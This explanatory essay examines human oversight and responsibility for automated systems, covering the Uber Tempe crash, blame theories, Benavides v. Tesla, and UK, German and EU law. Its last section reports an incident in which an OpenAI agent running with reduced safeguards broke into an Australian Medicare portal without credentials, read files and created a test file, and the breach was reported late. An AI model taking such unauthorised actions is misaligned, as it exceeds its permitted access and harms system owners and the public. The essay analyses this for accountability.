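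About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators per car from two to one, which let it run more cars. A camera recorded the remaining operator, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones and dismissed nine of them. Uber had 254 operators in Tempe alone. It had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, with no experience in safety management.

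The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

#### One prosecution

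The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Yavapai County. In March 2019 the county attorney there, Sheila Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and sent the case back. Her office gave no further reasons, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article, notes that Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family.

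Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023. Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) put her on supervised probation for three years and required her to pay restitution for the victims' economic losses.

Because she pleaded guilty, no jury heard the dispute about her phones. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that, according to her lawyers, the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee. If so, she was still not watching the road, but Uber's share of the blame might be larger. She had instead told the NTSB that she was using the car's tablet, but the tablet's log contradicts that.

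### Was anyone in control?

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that machines that learn can cause harm that nobody can fairly be held responsible for. We normally hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and control. If a machine forms its own rules from experience, its maker may be unable to predict its behaviour, and its operator may be unable to correct it in time. Matthias thought that society would have to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

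Tempe is a poor example of such a gap. The shifting classifications may have come from what the software had learned, but people wrote the rules that discarded Herzberg's earlier positions and delayed the braking. They could also foresee the situation, because Uber trained its operators to watch for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Many people could have been asked to answer for these choices, though prosecutors charged none of them.

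Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone fits the prosecution better. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a nearby person who had little control over it. That person absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The crew of Air France 447 are one of her examples.

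The comparison only partly fits Vasquez. She had no say over the disabled braking, the one-second delay or the loss of a second operator. But she could have put the phone away, and that would probably have saved Herzberg. If she had been watching carefully and still missed a pedestrian in dark clothing, she would be a much clearer example of Elish's idea.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven ask instead what it would take for people to control such a system. Their *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) draws on the debate about autonomous weapons and sets two conditions:

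- Tracking: the system responds to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and to the facts relevant to those reasons.
- Tracing: its behaviour can be traced to at least one person who is able to understand what it can do, and to recognise that others may justly hold her responsible for its effects.

A person in the road is about the strongest reason for a car to brake. Uber's car failed the tracking condition because it did not brake hard for Herzberg even after it had detected that a collision was imminent. An attentive operator could have braked instead, so tracking depends on the car and the operator together. Uber weakened its own control by relying so heavily on the operator's attention and then rarely checking it.

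It is harder to judge whether the tracing condition was met. The engineers understood the braking rules and the operator understood her duty to watch, but nobody at Uber with the right expertise had the job of asking whether those rules were safe, given how people behave when they have to watch. One could argue that the condition was met because several people should have asked, or that it failed because nobody was well placed to. The condition is therefore more useful before a system goes into service, when a company can still give someone that job, than for dividing blame afterwards.

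### The case for blaming the supervisor

The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". This argument is serious because she had accepted a paid job protecting other people, had completed at least three weeks of training, and knew that Uber banned phones. Uber's failings do not excuse hers, since two parties can both be fully to blame for the same death.

The timing also counts against Vasquez, because the show was already streaming a few minutes before the car reached the public road. The vigilance decrement can excuse someone who tries to watch and gradually starts missing things, but it does not explain starting a show before the watch begins. Complacency is a better explanation, since she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and the car had presumably given her little reason to worry. But a person can still resist a foreseeable temptation, and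 most people would not excuse someone for failing to watch because nothing had gone wrong recently.

Punishing supervisors might also make others more careful, but the effect is probably modest. A driver who looks at her phone already risks her life, and a small extra risk of prosecution may not change her behaviour much. The threat of dismissal had not stopped Uber's operators from doing this either. Penalties for companies could well prevent more crashes, because a company can change the working conditions of hundreds of operators at once.

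It seems fair to blame Vasquez for not watching, and Uber for building a test programme in which one person's inattention was likely to kill someone. Her plea to endangerment instead of homicide was roughly proportionate to her share of the blame. The decision to clear Uber without giving reasons is harder to defend.

### How people divide the blame

Edmond Awad and colleagues tested public intuitions about blame in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). Participants read about invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver and a secondary driver who could override the first, and either could be a human or a machine.

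When only the human or only the machine made a mistake, participants put more blame on the one that made it. When both made mistakes, as when the machine drove towards a pedestrian and the human failed to intervene, participants blamed the machine less than when it alone made the same sort of error. They put more of the blame on the human, even when the human was only the backup.

In Tempe, too, the car did not stop and the person did not correct it. The researchers worry that juries will therefore be too lenient on manufacturers, and suggest setting safety standards by regulation instead. But their participants read short descriptions, whereas a real jury can spend weeks hearing about the system's design and why people stop watching, and may divide blame differently.

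### What courts and legislators have done

#### A jury splits the fault

In 2019 a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides and seriously injuring her boyfriend. The driver had bent down to look for a dropped phone. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame.

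In August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

The driver received the larger share of the blame, as Awad and colleagues' results would suggest, but he had also made an unusually serious mistake. The verdict shows that a manufacturer can be held liable even when the driver is obviously at fault. However, one jury's decision under Florida law sets no general rule about how much a carmaker owes when a Level 2 driver looks away.

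#### Immunity until the transition demand expires

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car the government has authorised as self-driving may have a "user-in-charge", someone who is in a position to drive but is not driving. While the automation is on, the user cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives. If it speeds or runs a red light, the regulator deals with the company that took responsibility for the car when it was authorised. The user must still be fit to drive and is responsible for matters such as insurance.

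When the car issues a transition demand, she has a set period in which to take control. Her immunity ends with that period, and she can then be liable as a driver even if she has not touched the wheel. The car must also be able to cope safely if she does not respond, as it must under UN Regulation 157.

This is much fairer than expecting her to catch whatever the car misses, but how fair depends on the length of the period. If regulators base it on the average takeover time, slower drivers will be legally to blame even when they did their best. The government aimed to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027. The scheme doesn't protect a BlueCruise driver, because BlueCruise is a Level 2 system and the law treats the person behind the wheel as the driver.

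#### Germany keeps the driver partly on duty

Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to let drivers of highly automated cars turn their attention away from the road. The person who switches on the automation still counts as the driver and must stay receptive enough to take over without delay, whether the system signals her to or the circumstances make it obvious that it can no longer be used as intended.

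The second duty is awkward because a driver who is legitimately reading may not notice that circumstances have become obvious, and a court will judge her with hindsight. German law limits the effect on victims by making the vehicle's keeper liable regardless of fault. This liability is capped and backed by compulsory insurance. A victim therefore does not first have to prove whether the driver or the software failed.

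A 2021 law added rules for Level 4 vehicles, which must have a "technical supervisor". The supervisor can approve a manoeuvre the vehicle proposes or switch the vehicle off remotely, but does not have to watch it continuously. This job is much closer to a robotaxi assistant's than to Vasquez's.

#### The EU's two approaches

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

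The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 14 covers few of the supervisors discussed so far, because it does not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules, and a general coding agent is usually not high-risk.

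The EU's new product liability directive may matter more to people who get hurt. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can presume a defect if the company refuses, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely.

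Under the directive, a third party's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If an inattentive driver and a defective car together injure a pedestrian, she can claim the full amount from the manufacturer, which may then try to recover part of it from the driver. In Florida, by contrast, Tesla owed only its third of the compensation. The directive would not help the pedestrian if a court decided that the car was not defective, on the grounds that its manual told the driver to watch. But courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, and after decades of research on vigilance, a manufacturer can hardly claim that it did not expect inattention.

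### Can a duty to supervise excuse a bad system?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules like Article 14 can make matters worse. He reviewed 41 policies on government algorithms, such as those that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The policies relied on people to catch the algorithms' mistakes, but he found that the evidence mostly shows people cannot do this reliably.

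Green also argues that the human check does harm, because it makes a flawed algorithm seem acceptable. An agency can adopt a tool it could not otherwise defend, because a person makes the final decision. When the tool causes harm, the agency and the supplier can blame that person. The policy therefore helps create the moral crumple zones Elish described.

Uber's test programme worked much this way. Because an operator was there to brake, its engineers could justify a system that held off braking in an emergency. Nobody would have allowed that design on a public road without an operator.

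Green proposes that an agency should first have to show that using an algorithm is appropriate. If it plans to rely on human oversight, it should provide evidence that people can do this effectively, and the public or its representatives should be able to review the agency's case before the algorithm is used.

A weak human check can still be better than none if everything else stays the same. Anthropic's testers, for example, rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands. But if a company switches off a better safeguard because a supervisor is present, as happened in the Volvo, the weak check can leave people less safe.

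A second reply is that oversight can work under the right conditions. Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, list four: the overseer needs enough power to change the outcome, enough access to the relevant information, enough self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Vasquez had the power, and would have had most of the information if she had looked up. Long hours of uneventful watching undermine self-control, and Uber did little to check whether her intentions fit the role. The list is compatible with Green's argument and describes what the evidence he requires would have to cover.

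People may also want a human involved for reasons unrelated to catching errors. Someone refused a benefit may want to explain her circumstances to a person who can change the decision. That is a good reason to keep a human reviewer in such decisions, but not a reason to believe the reviewer will catch a faulty calculation.

Green's remedy could become a formality too, since an agency can commission a favourable study as easily as it can hire someone to click "approve". But others can check a published study, and planting errors like those Anthropic used is a fairly easy way to do so. His demand for evidence seems right, particularly where an organisation wants to remove another safeguard because a person will be watching.

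### What investigators need to know

The Tempe crash is unusually well documented because the car was a test vehicle full of sensors. Investigators could establish what the system detected, when it sounded an alert, where the operator was looking and what the company knew about its operators. Without the car's log, the one-second delay might never have been discovered, and the video of the operator looking down would have seemed to fully explain the crash.

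Ordinary cars do not have to record this much. After the BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB found that data about partial automation remained inconsistent and hard for police, investigators and regulators to obtain. The data Ford's cars sent to the company did not directly include signs of a crash, such as an airbag going off, so manufacturers can be slow to learn of a crash.

In letters sent in April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA for two new requirements covering all new cars capable of Level 2 driving:

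- The car should automatically notify its manufacturer of any crash serious enough to be reported to NHTSA.
- Its event data recorder should store whether the automation was available and engaged, whether it refused to switch on, what alerts it gave the driver, and any faults in systems such as emergency braking and driver monitoring.

There is reason to doubt that NHTSA will adopt these requirements. The NTSB made similar requests in 2017. In the same letters it closed three of them as "unacceptable action", its label for an inadequate response.

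The minimum list also leaves out where the driver was looking. For the San Antonio crash, a record of alerts alone would have shown two warnings and then 8 seconds without one, and a court could easily have concluded that the driver was watching. Records without gaze data would show fairly well what the car did, but could leave the driver's conduct open to dispute.

Victims also need access to the data. In the *Benavides* case, the plaintiffs' expert recovered crash data from the car's computer that Tesla had said it could not find. Tesla denied hiding anything. If the data stays with a party that might be liable, victims depend on that party's competence and honesty. Germany requires highly automated cars to record when control passes between driver and system, when the system requests a takeover and when it has a fault. It also gives people with a claim a right to the relevant data.

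### An agent in a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had told it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it found a way to make the Medicare portal's server carry out its instructions without an account or password.

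The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

It took much longer for the people responsible to find out.

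| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the Australian agency | at least 29 days |
| From the email to its discovery in the agency's inbox | about 36 hours |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" (quoted in Information Age). It sent its notice at 2.42 on a September morning to an address for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia, which runs the portal, had not detected the intrusion. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September.

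#### Who answered for it

OpenAI said that "our models took actions we did not intend" (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026) and did not blame an individual. Albanese complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the breach and the delay. He also said that an investigation would examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

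This case is closer than Tempe to the gap Matthias described. Nobody seems to have told the agent to break in, and its developers may not have been able to predict that it would. Australia's Criminal Code generally punishes unauthorised access to restricted data only if someone intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, so an individual prosecution is hard to imagine. Dünya's *OpenAI ajanı devlet portalına girdi*, a Turkish news report, says officials were considering whether to refer the case to the police.

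But OpenAI could foresee the general danger without predicting this particular break-in. It chose to give an agent with reduced safeguards access to the internet and decided how closely to monitor the agent. The law has long held people responsible for risks of this kind. For example, someone who keeps a dangerous animal can be liable for a bite even if she could not have known whom it would attack. So it is reasonable to hold OpenAI responsible as a company, whether or not any employee committed a crime.

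Nobody at OpenAI was in a position like Vasquez's. A person could not have watched each of billions of runs, and approval fatigue would make it pointless to ask someone to approve every step. Having nobody in that position avoids making a junior employee a scapegoat, but it also means that no particular person had the job of stopping the agent. The closest equivalent on the Australian side might be whoever was meant to check the inbox. An inquiry that focused on those 36 hours would miss the 83 days before the email arrived.

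#### What has followed

The consequences reported by 1 December 2026 were mostly political and administrative. The government set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review and began a forensic investigation with the Australian Signals Directorate, its cyber intelligence agency. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, asked for the ageing portal's data to be moved to a better protected site. She released the emails and messages on 23 November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman.

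The documents complicate the government's early reassurances. In September Marles said that the agent's contact with three other Australian websites appeared entirely normal and involved only public information. One of these websites belonged to the health agency from which, according to the later timeline, the agent had tried to get non-public data. If the attempt failed, the contact may still have involved only public information, but trying to get restricted data is not normal use of a website.

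The government now plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Compensation law would do little in a case like this, because the direct damage was small and the main harm was that nobody told the government for almost three months. A fixed deadline for reporting such incidents would shorten the delay after OpenAI found out. To reduce the 54 days before that, developers would also have to check their agents' actions much sooner.
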